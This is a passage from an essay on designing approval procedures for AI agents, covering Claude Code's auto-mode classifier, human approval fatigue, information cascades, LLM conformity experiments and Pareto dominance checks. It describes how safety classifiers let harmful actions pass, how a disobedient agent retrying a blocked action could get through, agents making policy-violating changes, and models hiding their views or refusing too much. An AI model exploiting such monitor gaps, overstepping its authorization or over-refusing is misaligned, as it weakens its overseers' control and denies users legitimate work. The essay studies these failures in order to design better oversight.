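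| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False passes, among 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized | 6.6% | 17% |
| False passes, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The changes go in the direction Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts for parallel checks. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

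If the figures are accurate and one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a false pass is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a false block in Claude Code does little harm. Anthropic says that it usually leads to one retry, after which the agent finds another way.

Retries also add risk because each one gives a harmful action another chance to pass. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and three blocks in a row return control to the user. If an agent disobeyed and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, it would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same model would tend to block similar attempts.

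In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not approved a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

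An outside test gave much worse results on requests that were ambiguous by design. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes the test, which covered 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. The reported rates imply that 51 of the risky actions never reached the classifier because earlier rules let them through. BestHub's account is second-hand, and another language model did much of the labelling, but it illustrates that a permissive first rule is also a check in parallel, since its approval alone is enough to let an action through.

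According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

### Checks without the evidence

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent's explanations, or hostile text on a web page, from misleading the classifier. But the classifier also can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

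Missing evidence can make an extra check useless or harmful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle airline and retail requests under a written policy. The agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, could change bookings and orders in a database. Without checks, they made changes that violated the policy in 60 of 540 conversations, almost all of them about flights.

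Im then added three safeguards one after another. First, a language-model verifier judged each change before it took effect. Next, the agent got up to two chances to correct a rejected change. Finally, the system blocked any change that still failed and ended the conversation. Im compared matched pairs of conversations, one with no safeguards and one with all three. In 21 pairs, a forbidden change occurred only without the safeguards, and in 15 it occurred only with them. The difference was not statistically significant for either agent in either setting.

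For retail requests handled by GPT-4.1, the safeguards seemed to do harm. They turned 17 conversations in which the agent had correctly made or withheld a change into failures, and only four failures into successes. This difference, too, could be due to chance once Im accounted for the number of comparisons.

The logs show that valid requests failed in two of these conversations because the verifier received an incomplete summary, which kept only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, the order's status came at character 950, so the verifier repeatedly objected that nobody had confirmed it, and the system blocked a valid change. In the other, the summary left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three refusals. If the customer, the company and the reviewer all wanted a valid request to succeed, both outcomes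 were Pareto failures. Long messages were much more common in the retail tasks, but Im did not measure how many of the 17 failures incomplete summaries caused.

Giving a reviewer more information doesn't necessarily make it better at telling good actions from bad. Im also had language models judge 120 completed conversations that two people had labelled. Without the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 conversations with a forbidden change and failed 11 of the 55 that were fully correct. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55. A simple rule compared whether a task called for any change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 and failed only two correct conversations. But somebody has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule can't detect a change with the wrong content.

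### Human approvers and fatigue

Adding human approval to an unreliable AI check helps little if the person approves almost everything. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at larger and less frequent questions, though they may also reject plans for reasons other than danger.

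Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment became less attentive as they answered more prompts. They refused the planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts. Adding questions to an approval procedure can therefore make the human check worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the dangers of multi-agent systems.

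Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 143. The testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Users with more at stake would probably catch more of the commands that auto mode misses. Because the experiment planted only dangerous commands, it does not show how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked.

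Data from real use suggests the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

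### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two human checks on systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before the organization using such a system acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

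According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation postponed this part of the Act, so the rule will not apply to biometric systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the rule only if their design changes significantly.

If each of two people would confirm 20% of false matches, both would confirm only 4% if their mistakes were independent. If they shared a single decision in 40% of cases, as in the earlier model, and decided independently in the rest, both would confirm 10.4%. Verifying matches separately helps keep their mistakes independent, but two people who examine the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

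## Agreement that no reviewer privately supports

Reviewers can honestly misjudge an action, but an approval procedure can also fail because they approve something they privately oppose. The vote then looks unanimous even though everyone would have preferred another option.

### The trip to Abilene

*The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes four members of a family playing dominoes at home on a hot Sunday in Texas. Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. The other three agreed, and they drove there and back through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning. Afterwards, they discovered that all four would rather have stayed at home. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the visitors might be bored, and the others had agreed because everyone else seemed keen.

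As Harvey defines it, the paradox is that organizations often act against what their members really want and so defeat their own purposes. Staying at home Pareto-dominated the trip. Each person had something close to a veto, since one honest objection would probably have ended the plan, but a veto protects people from outcomes worse than the default only if they use it.

In Harvey's business example, the president, vice-president for research and research manager of a company called Ozyx each told a consultant in private that an expensive project would fail and that continuing it could ruin the company. None of them had told the others. The vice-president feared being fired for questioning the project, and the president feared that the vice-president would resign if it ended. The research manager wrote ambiguous progress reports so that the other two could read them as they liked. At the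 budget meeting, they praised the project and voted unanimously to fund it for another year. The company later failed to meet its payroll and went through two years of cutbacks.

### Conformity and pluralistic ignorance

People who conform go along with a view that others hold, or at least state openly. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested conformity in language models in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A model answered questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of which were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading opinions, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were misleading.

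In the Abilene case, there was no majority to conform to. Harvey argues that people in this position often feel group pressure that nobody is exerting. An objection would have revealed that everyone agreed with it, whereas an objection to a real majority will probably lose.

The false belief behind such cases is often pluralistic ignorance, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes as a group's shared misperception of itself. An early survey found that most White members of college fraternities did not personally object to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to exclude them. They wrongly believed that most other members objected.

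Pluralistic ignorance can occur without leading to a decision, and even when people want different things. As with the House of Lords, the existing policy would not be Pareto-dominated if a single member sincerely preferred it.

### When following others is reasonable

Reviewers can also approve a bad action through an information cascade, without hiding their opinions or misjudging anyone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which each person's best choice no longer depends on their own private evidence, because other people's choices outweigh it.

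Suppose an action is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and reviewers check it one after another. Each check is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The reviewers all want the right decision, but they see only the earlier votes, not what the earlier checks found.

The first reviewer votes according to their check. The second reviewer votes the same way if their check agrees with that vote, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. The second reviewer will therefore follow a first approval 85% of the time if the action is safe and 65% of the time if it is harmful.

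Now suppose the first two approve, but the third reviewer's check finds a problem. The probability of this sequence is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785 if the action is safe and 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365 if it is harmful. The action is therefore safe with probability 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so the third reviewer should approve despite the warning.

The third reviewer would have approved whatever their check found, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from their vote. The fourth reviewer and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the third. If the first check misses a problem and the coin toss favors approval, all nine reviewers can approve the action even though the other eight checks found a problem.

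For checks with accuracy p, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the probability that a long line of reviewers settles on the right decision as

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With p = 0.7, the group is right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than a single reviewer's 70%. A majority vote based on nine independent checks would be right 90% of the time.

Putting a slightly better reviewer first makes the result worse. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time, the second should always copy them, and so should everyone else. The whole panel is then right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the senior judges' influence.

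The reviewers in a cascade sincerely think approval is the better choice, unlike the family that went to Abilene. They also differ from the reviewers deciding when to restart a server, who responded to earlier votes strategically because they wanted different outcomes. A cascade is easy to break. If the reviewers learned that one additional check had found a problem, the third reviewer's own warning would be enough to justify a refusal.

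### Cascades among language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) tested 13 models for herding. Each group had 720 agents, all based on the same model. One at a time, the agents chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, they could see how many recommendations each song already had.

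For all 13 models, when the songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later recommendations better than the songs' popularity among agents who chose independently did. Recommendations also moved about four times as far from independent judgement as in a similar experiment with people, although that experiment used real music and counted downloads. GPT-5 came close to the human result, and models with higher capability scores generally herded less. But no song is the correct choice, so the experiment doesn't show how often herding leads to mistakes.

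*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology (2026)* reports the opposite trend with size in systems where several agents assess an application in turn. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Near-total agreement doesn't prove the agents were following each other, because models often make the same mistakes independently, as Kohli's nine judges did. The paper proposes testing this more directly by checking whether earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does.

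The paper also reports that vague wording can mislead later reviewers. Denials rose by 23% when an earlier agent used phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" instead of describing the same data neutrally.

### The Phantom Consensus experiment

Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested in *Phantom Consensus* whether vague comments could turn a group against its own correct judgement. They wrote 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy and workplace safety. In each, four copies of the same model had to choose whether to proceed with the action, block it, or defer it for further review. Each scenario had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

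In one scenario, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous digital wallets. The client's paperwork is complete but the explanation is vague, so the correct answer is to defer, and the plausible wrong answer is to proceed.

The agents first gave private verdicts without seeing any comments. They then judged the same case with comments that seemed to come from the other agents. These comments hinted at the wrong answer without recommending it. In the bank scenario, one comment pointed out that the client had provided all the required documents. Each agent gave a public decision and estimated what the others privately thought. Finally, the agents saw the others' real private verdicts and decided again.

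| Model | Right in private | Right after comments | Groups that went from right to wrong | Right after disclosure | Individual failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 78.7% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 16.5% | 78.1% | 91.4% |
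| Phi-4 | 76.0% | 59.3% | 17.1% | 75.3% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 72.5% | 97.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 99.6% |

The comments lowered accuracy by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. The fourth column gives the share of all scenarios in which at least three agents were right in private but at most one was right after the comments. The last column gives the share of agents that returned to the right answer after disclosure, among those that were right in private but wrong after the comments.

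In one content moderation case, all four copies of Qwen 2.5 32B privately chose to defer. After reading the comments, all four chose to proceed, and each estimated that the others' private choice was to proceed.

The comments also led many groups away from the right answer without producing a consensus on the answer they hinted at. Qwen 2.5 32B's groups went from right to wrong in 43.3% of scenarios, but only 20.8% of scenarios ended with at least three of the four agents choosing the hinted answer.

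### Neutral comments and explicit votes

Two control conditions help separate the effect of the hints from other causes. In the first, the agents read neutral comments, such as a remark that the decision should depend on the policy and the facts. If extra text alone were enough to confuse the agents, these comments should have done as much harm as the hints.

For most models, the neutral comments lowered accuracy little or not at all. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the plausible wrong answer 59.4% of the time after the hints but only 11.6% of the time after the neutral comments. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. It was right 57.2% of the time after the neutral comments, slightly less often than after the hints, so its drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the hints misled it.

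The second control tested open conformity by telling the agents that a majority of the others supported the wrong answer. For most models, this was about as persuasive as the hints. Four models chose the wrong answer slightly more often after the hints, and the other five did so more often after being told about the majority. But only the hint condition asked the agents to estimate what the others thought, which may itself have affected their decisions.

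The agents wrongly estimated the others' private majority 56% to 77% of the time. But Sheshanarayana and colleagues had written the comments to mislead and told the agents to base their estimates only on them. And the model with the fewest wrong estimates, Qwen 2.5 7B, most often moved from the right answer to the one hinted at. This makes it doubtful that false beliefs about the group caused most of the failures.

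The success of disclosure doesn't settle the matter either, because the other agents' private verdicts were usually right and an agent could return to the right answer just by copying them. Among people, correcting a false belief about the group may change little. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others shared their concern about the climate, but that telling them the true figure was largely ineffective.

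The experiment also provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the comments were scripted, the agents never talked to each other, and most of the models were small or already old by late 2026.

### From wrong answers to Pareto failures

*Phantom Consensus* measured whether decisions were correct, not what the agents preferred. If all four agents want the correct answer, a wrong group decision is Pareto-inefficient in hindsight, like a false pass. But that doesn't make it an example of the Abilene paradox, in which everyone prefers another option at the time they agree.

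An agent that deferred in private and later chose to proceed may have changed its mind because it found the comments convincing. The instructions for the public decision did not remind agents of their private verdicts, and nobody asked for their private views again after they had read the comments.

Evidence of a Pareto failure would require each reviewer's full ranking of the three options, collected privately before the discussion and again just after the vote, and a stated rule for turning the votes into an outcome. Private verdicts alone are not enough, because *Phantom Consensus* counted a group as right in private if three of its four agents were right, so the fourth might have preferred the final decision.

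*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) comes closer to testing preferences. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a requirement to work in the office five days a week. YS assigned 16 agents a private objection and the other four genuine support. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the objectors spoke neutrally or favourably about the policy in public.

The objectors were told to fit in and not be difficult. Without those instructions and the suggestion that most others supported the policy, the rates were still between 52% and 92%. The objectors then received a message that openly criticized the policy and asked whether anyone else had doubts. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the models, and in 48% for GPT-4o, whereas Harvey expected such honesty to resolve an Abilene paradox quickly.

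This is good evidence that language models can hide views assigned to them, but it doesn't show a Pareto failure, because the agents never voted and four of them privately supported the policy. A version in which all 20 agents opposed the policy and then voted on it would test this directly.

### Groups that fail to agree

A group can also reach a dominated outcome because it never agrees on anything. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number to another. The agents exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if two-thirds voted to do so. They succeeded only if they all held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

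Even without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Most failures were timeouts. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Merely mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

These timeouts are clearer Pareto failures, judged by the agents' assigned goals, than anything in *Phantom Consensus*. Under the instructions, a timeout was a loss for every agent and agreement was a win for every agent, so agreeing on any of the starting numbers would have been better for all of them. An approval panel could fail the same way if it had to agree on one of several acceptable plans before a deadline and the default was to do nothing. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, so stronger ones may do much better.

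A vote can end a discussion without full agreement, but this doesn't always improve the answer. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared voting with consensus using Llama 3 models. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting worked better on logic problems. Groups did better when each agent first produced its own answer, and worse when discussions ran longer. These results come from models much older than today's and measure accuracy, not whether the agents preferred the outcome.

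Stopping at the first majority can also be a mistake. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answered 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent corrected its error, and the right answer, 13, became the majority. Ruan and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until agreement is stable. But a cascade can also produce a stable majority for the wrong answer.

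It may matter more whether agents see each other's reasoning or only their conclusions. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of general knowledge questions rose from 43% to 79% after it saw other agents' answers and reasoning. In *Phantom Consensus*, the same model saw only the private verdicts of three copies of itself, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.1%. The tasks differed, but the contrast fits cascade theory, in which reviewers who see all the earlier evidence eventually settle on the right decision, while those who see only the votes may never do so.

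## Safeguards and what each one guarantees

An approval panel can reach a dominated outcome because of its agenda, its vetoes, an outdated approval or a consensus that nobody really shares. A designer can address these causes one by one, or add a final check that catches a dominated outcome whatever its cause.

### A final dominance check

The check runs after the procedure has produced a provisional outcome and before the agent acts on it:

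1. Make the provisional outcome the candidate.
2. Go through the other listed options in a fixed order. If every participant prefers the next option to the candidate, that option becomes the new candidate.
3. If the candidate has changed, hold one vote between it and the provisional outcome, and switch only if everyone votes to switch.

When the migration panel votes at face value, the provisional outcome is a full move without a backup (D). All three reviewers prefer a full move with a backup (A) to D, so A becomes the candidate. Reviewer 2 prefers A to both B and C, so neither replaces it. The panel then votes unanimously for A over D.

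One pass through the list is enough to find an efficient substitute, because everyone prefers each new candidate to the one it replaces. If everyone preferred some listed option to the final candidate, they would also have preferred it to the candidate it was compared with, so it would have become the new candidate. After that, only an option that everyone liked even better could have replaced it, so the final candidate could not be one that everyone liked less.

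With n participants and m options, the check needs at most n(m − 1) comparisons. The migration panel needs at most nine, and three reviewers judging a plan with ten yes-or-no parts need at most 3,069. A computer that already has the rankings can do this instantly. Without them, each reviewer of the ten-part plan might have to answer 1,023 questions, although the check can drop an option as soon as one reviewer prefers the candidate.

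A panel with random rankings would rarely need the extra vote.

The guarantee covers only the options on the list, and it depends on truthful answers. It also doesn't make the result fair. A is only reviewer 1's third choice, and reviewers 1 and 3 both prefer B to A.

### Why there should be only one vote

In the final vote, one reviewer's choice matters only if all the others vote to switch. That reviewer then decides between the substitute and the provisional outcome, so nobody can gain by voting against the one they prefer. This assumes the reviewers know which outcome they prefer. If they share a goal but are unsure of the facts, they may treat each other's votes as evidence, like jurors under a unanimity rule.

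Language models seem able to cast this kind of vote, since the voters in Ali's bargaining games never rejected a plan that was better for everyone than the fallback. The proposer was the weak point, and the dominance check finds such plans automatically.

Reviewers have more reason to misstate their preferences when the check has several substitutes to choose from. Suppose two reviewers' decisions leave a server running without a restart, though both would rather restart it, the first preferring tonight and the second tomorrow. If "tonight" comes first on the list, it becomes the candidate, and "tomorrow" can't replace it because the first reviewer objects. The second reviewer could get "tomorrow" by falsely claiming to prefer no restart to a restart tonight.

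The second reviewer can get "tomorrow" by falsely claiming to prefer no restart to a restart tonight. But if the first reviewer also lies, and claims to prefer no restart to one tomorrow, the check finds no substitute and the server isn't restarted. A second vote would also give the second reviewer a reason to vote against "tonight" if they knew that "tomorrow" would come up after "tonight" failed.

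No choice of rule removes this problem completely. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers deterministic voting rules that can select any of three or more options. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, some set of preferences gives someone a reason to misreport. The theorem doesn't apply to the final vote, which has only two possible outcomes. A designer could make the whole check safe from misreporting by naming a single substitute in advance, but the check would then miss every other option that everyone prefers.

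### Decoys

A final check can also reward people for proposing bad options. Suppose D is not on the migration panel's list at first. Voting at face value on A, B and C, the reviewers choose B over A and then C over B, so they postpone the migration, which is reviewer 2's third choice. If reviewer 2 now adds D to the end of the agenda, D beats C and the check replaces D with A, reviewer 2's favourite, even though A lost to B.

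Removing dominated options before the first vote would prevent this. The panel would drop D at the start and choose C, as it would have without the decoy. Every remaining option would be efficient, so the outcome would be efficient however the reviewers voted. Finding the dominated options requires comparing every pair, which takes 18 comparisons for the migration panel and about 1.6 million for the plan with ten parts.

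But early screening gives reviewers more reason to lie. If reviewer 2 claimed to prefer D to A, D would stay on the list and win, an outcome reviewer 2 prefers to C. The final check therefore protects better against a dominated outcome, while early screening protects better against decoys.

### Safeguards against particular causes

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
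| Final dominance check | Keeping an outcome when everyone prefers another listed option | Truthful answers and a good list of options | Collecting preferences, and sometimes one more vote |
| Pairwise instead of one-at-a-time agenda | Forward-looking reviewers adopting a dominated option | Reviewers who know the agenda and each other's rankings | All options must be on the table at the start |
| Votes on whole plans | Good parts adding up to a bad plan, and missed package deals | Someone proposing the right plan | 2ᵖ possible plans for p yes-or-no parts |
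| Fresh approval after every change | Acting on approval of an earlier version | Reviewers comparing the new version with the old one | Repeated requests |
| Private verdicts before discussion | Copying, and false beliefs about what others think | Verdicts that are honest and independent | An extra round |
| Escalation instead of a silent default | Outcomes that nobody chose | Someone available who can see the options | Delay and human attention |
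| Review effort matched to stakes | Careless approval of important actions | Correct judgement of the stakes | Less protection for actions that only look minor |

Changing the agenda is easy, but it helps only if the designer knows how the reviewers vote. The migration panel reached D on a pairwise agenda when reviewers took each vote at face value, and on a one-at-a-time agenda when they anticipated later votes. There is little evidence on which way AI reviewers vote, so a final check that works in both cases is safer.

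Voting on whole plans makes sense because the effect of one step often depends on the others. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that what an agent did before a step matters. But it also notes that a language model decides the actions, their order and their number as it goes along, so there may be no complete plan to approve at the start. Reviewers could instead approve an outline of the plan and ask to see it again if the agent departs from it.

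The other difficulty is the number of possible plans. A plan with thirty yes-or-no parts has more than a billion possible versions, so reviewers can only vote on a short list, and the best version may not be on it. A rule that builds the plan automatically doesn't necessarily solve this. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) studies a rule designed to give groups of voters their fair share of the winners. In one example, the rule selects a and b, although c and d would give at least one voter more approved winners and no voter fewer.

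According to *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting* (2026), no fast algorithm can always find a committee that is Pareto-efficient and meets a basic standard of fair representation, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This might be a problem for a system that assembles packages from hundreds of permissions, but not for a panel choosing among a dozen packages.

What fresh approval guarantees depends on the question approvers are asked. Suppose three approvers have agreed to send an email tonight, and someone then changes it to tomorrow. If they are asked whether the new version is acceptable, all three may say yes because they would rather send it tomorrow than never, even though they all prefer tonight. If they are asked whether they prefer the new version to the old one, they will say no. When every change must pass the second test, no series of changes can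 leave any approver worse off than under the version they first approved. Besanson's procedure of correcting first and then rechecking everything reduces the number of requests, but it only tests the final version against the rules.

Private verdicts matter more when the order of speaking has a large effect. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* tested four agents (a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager) in all 24 possible speaking orders. With Llama 3.2 3B, approval rates ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% depending on the order. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, they ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. Randomizing the order would stop anyone from exploiting this, but the result would still depend on luck. Collecting private verdicts first lets the designer compare them with the final decision. The verdicts need to be full rankings for the designer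 to detect a dominated outcome.

### When nobody decides

In the software Kaesberg used, if the agents don't reach a decision by vote within the allowed number of rounds, the first agent's solution becomes the group's answer. This isn't necessarily inefficient, because nothing can dominate that solution if it is the first agent's favourite. A similar default would have helped the agents in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, for whom any of the starting numbers was better than a timeout. But a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the group agreed on it or ran out of rounds.

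AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and how easily they can be reversed. Low-risk actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. It recommends that an unanswered request go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. This is vendor guidance and comes without test results. The tiers should reduce approval fatigue, but an agent could still do something serious through a series of steps that each look minor.

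A unanimous group can be wrong, so escalating only when its members disagree will miss some errors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a way to catch some of these errors in *From Debate to Decision*. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. The system averaged the probabilities and kept every answer above a threshold set using questions with known answers. It acted on the answer if only one remained and passed the answers to a person if several did.

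The models ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 cases, and the system flagged 81.9% of them. The threshold guarantees that the answers kept include the right one at least 95% of the time, on average over similar questions, but not that the system is right 95% of the time when it acts alone. Simpler rules, such as escalating whenever the top probability is low, caught about as many errors. The test used exam questions, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent's actions, where there may be no answer key for setting the threshold.

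### Hard limits and preferences

Team leads X and Y each gained nine hours a month by giving up a veto over one extra hour of work. Nobody should be able to trade away a rule against leaking medical records in the same way. That rule is a constraint, which determines which options are available, whereas the leads' vetoes expressed preferences, which rank those options.

*Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) expresses this distinction as a formula. Its system looks for the combination of actions with the highest total utility for the agents, among those that obey company policy and keep total risk below a set limit. That combination is Pareto-efficient among the permitted ones, because any permitted alternative that helped one agent without hurting another would have a higher total. This holds even if a forbidden combination would be better for every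 agent.

A dominance check should also draw its substitutes only from permitted options. Otherwise it could replace a lawful outcome with an unlawful one that all the reviewers like.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the example of an office building that can earn money from the electricity grid by using less power on a hot afternoon. The tenants' agent may agree to raise the maximum temperature from the usual 26°C to 27°C in return for compensation. But no deal may take an occupied room above 28°C, because some of the people in it are not party to the negotiation and may be more vulnerable to heat.

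The building's agent first proposes a cut of 150 kilowatts, more than the grid requested, because a larger cut earns more. A computer model predicts a peak temperature of 27.5°C, with a margin of one degree either way. The system blocks the plan because the temperature could reach 28.5°C. The agent then proposes cooling the building beforehand and cutting 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is now 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the plan goes ahead.

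Ghoroghi has not tested this design, and the margin of error is only illustrative. But the example gives useful criteria for when to enforce a limit by blocking an action: the harm is immediate, it falls on people who can't renegotiate, and the system can check for it in time. The building's carbon budget doesn't meet all three, so Ghoroghi would enforce it through later audits. Changing a hard limit would require notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval.

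There is some evidence that reviewers enforce hard limits better when they have no power over anything else. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, the evidence requirement raised the share of final choices within the limits, compared with broad override, by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral in the portfolio tasks, and by 7.6 and 1.0 points in the policy tasks.

Hard limits do harm when people use them to protect ordinary preferences. If X and Y could each declare "no extra work for my team" a hard limit, their package deal would be forbidden, and a dominance check that compares only permitted options would not detect the problem.

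A limited veto is a possible compromise for strong objections that don't justify a hard limit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that makes a group's blocking power proportional to its size. A group of s people out of n can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it.

In the migration example, a single reviewer out of three can block an option only if they prefer more than two-thirds of the options to it. With four options, each reviewer can therefore block only their last choice. If each disapproves of only that option, reviewer 1 blocks D, reviewer 2 blocks B and reviewer 3 blocks C. That leaves A, which is efficient and nobody's last choice.

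A veto that lets each reviewer block only a few options would be a poor way to enforce a hard limit. With eight options and three reviewers, a single reviewer could block only the two they like least. If an agent proposed three plans that broke the limit, it could get one of them past that reviewer.

### What an efficient outcome can still get wrong

The most serious objection to a dominance check is that it serves only the reviewers. Suppose a panel's votes have produced an email that tells customers about their right to a refund, but every reviewer would rather leave that out. With the check, the reviewers would switch to the shorter email, and the customers would be worse off than without it. A hard limit or a voting participant who represents the customers can protect them.

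Finding everyone whose interests count is harder when agents work for different organizations. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between such agents can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address. A dominance check has the same limit, because one company usually can't require another to reveal its rankings.

The opposite problem is that the Pareto test may almost never flag a refusal. Doing nothing is efficient whenever one participant likes it best, so a reviewer told to prevent any loss of data can make every refusal efficient. This becomes more likely as panels grow. If participants ranked four options at random, doing nothing would be somebody's favourite 58% of the time with three participants and 92% with nine. A designer who wants to know whether a panel refuses too much therefore has to measure what is lost when it refuses, instead of relying on the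 Pareto test.

As with the old logs, the check should use rankings based on people's preferences instead of the AI reviewers' assigned goals, though an AI system may have to estimate those preferences.

Suppose the check's estimate of which of two options a person prefers is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If three people all prefer a substitute, the check will detect this 73% of the time. With nine people, this falls to 39%. If only two of three people prefer the substitute, the check will wrongly propose it 8% of the time. The final vote stops those wrong proposals as long as the people themselves cast it. But the check cannot recover the substitutes it missed, so the lack of a proposal is weak evidence that an outcome was efficient.

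### Legislatures for AI agents

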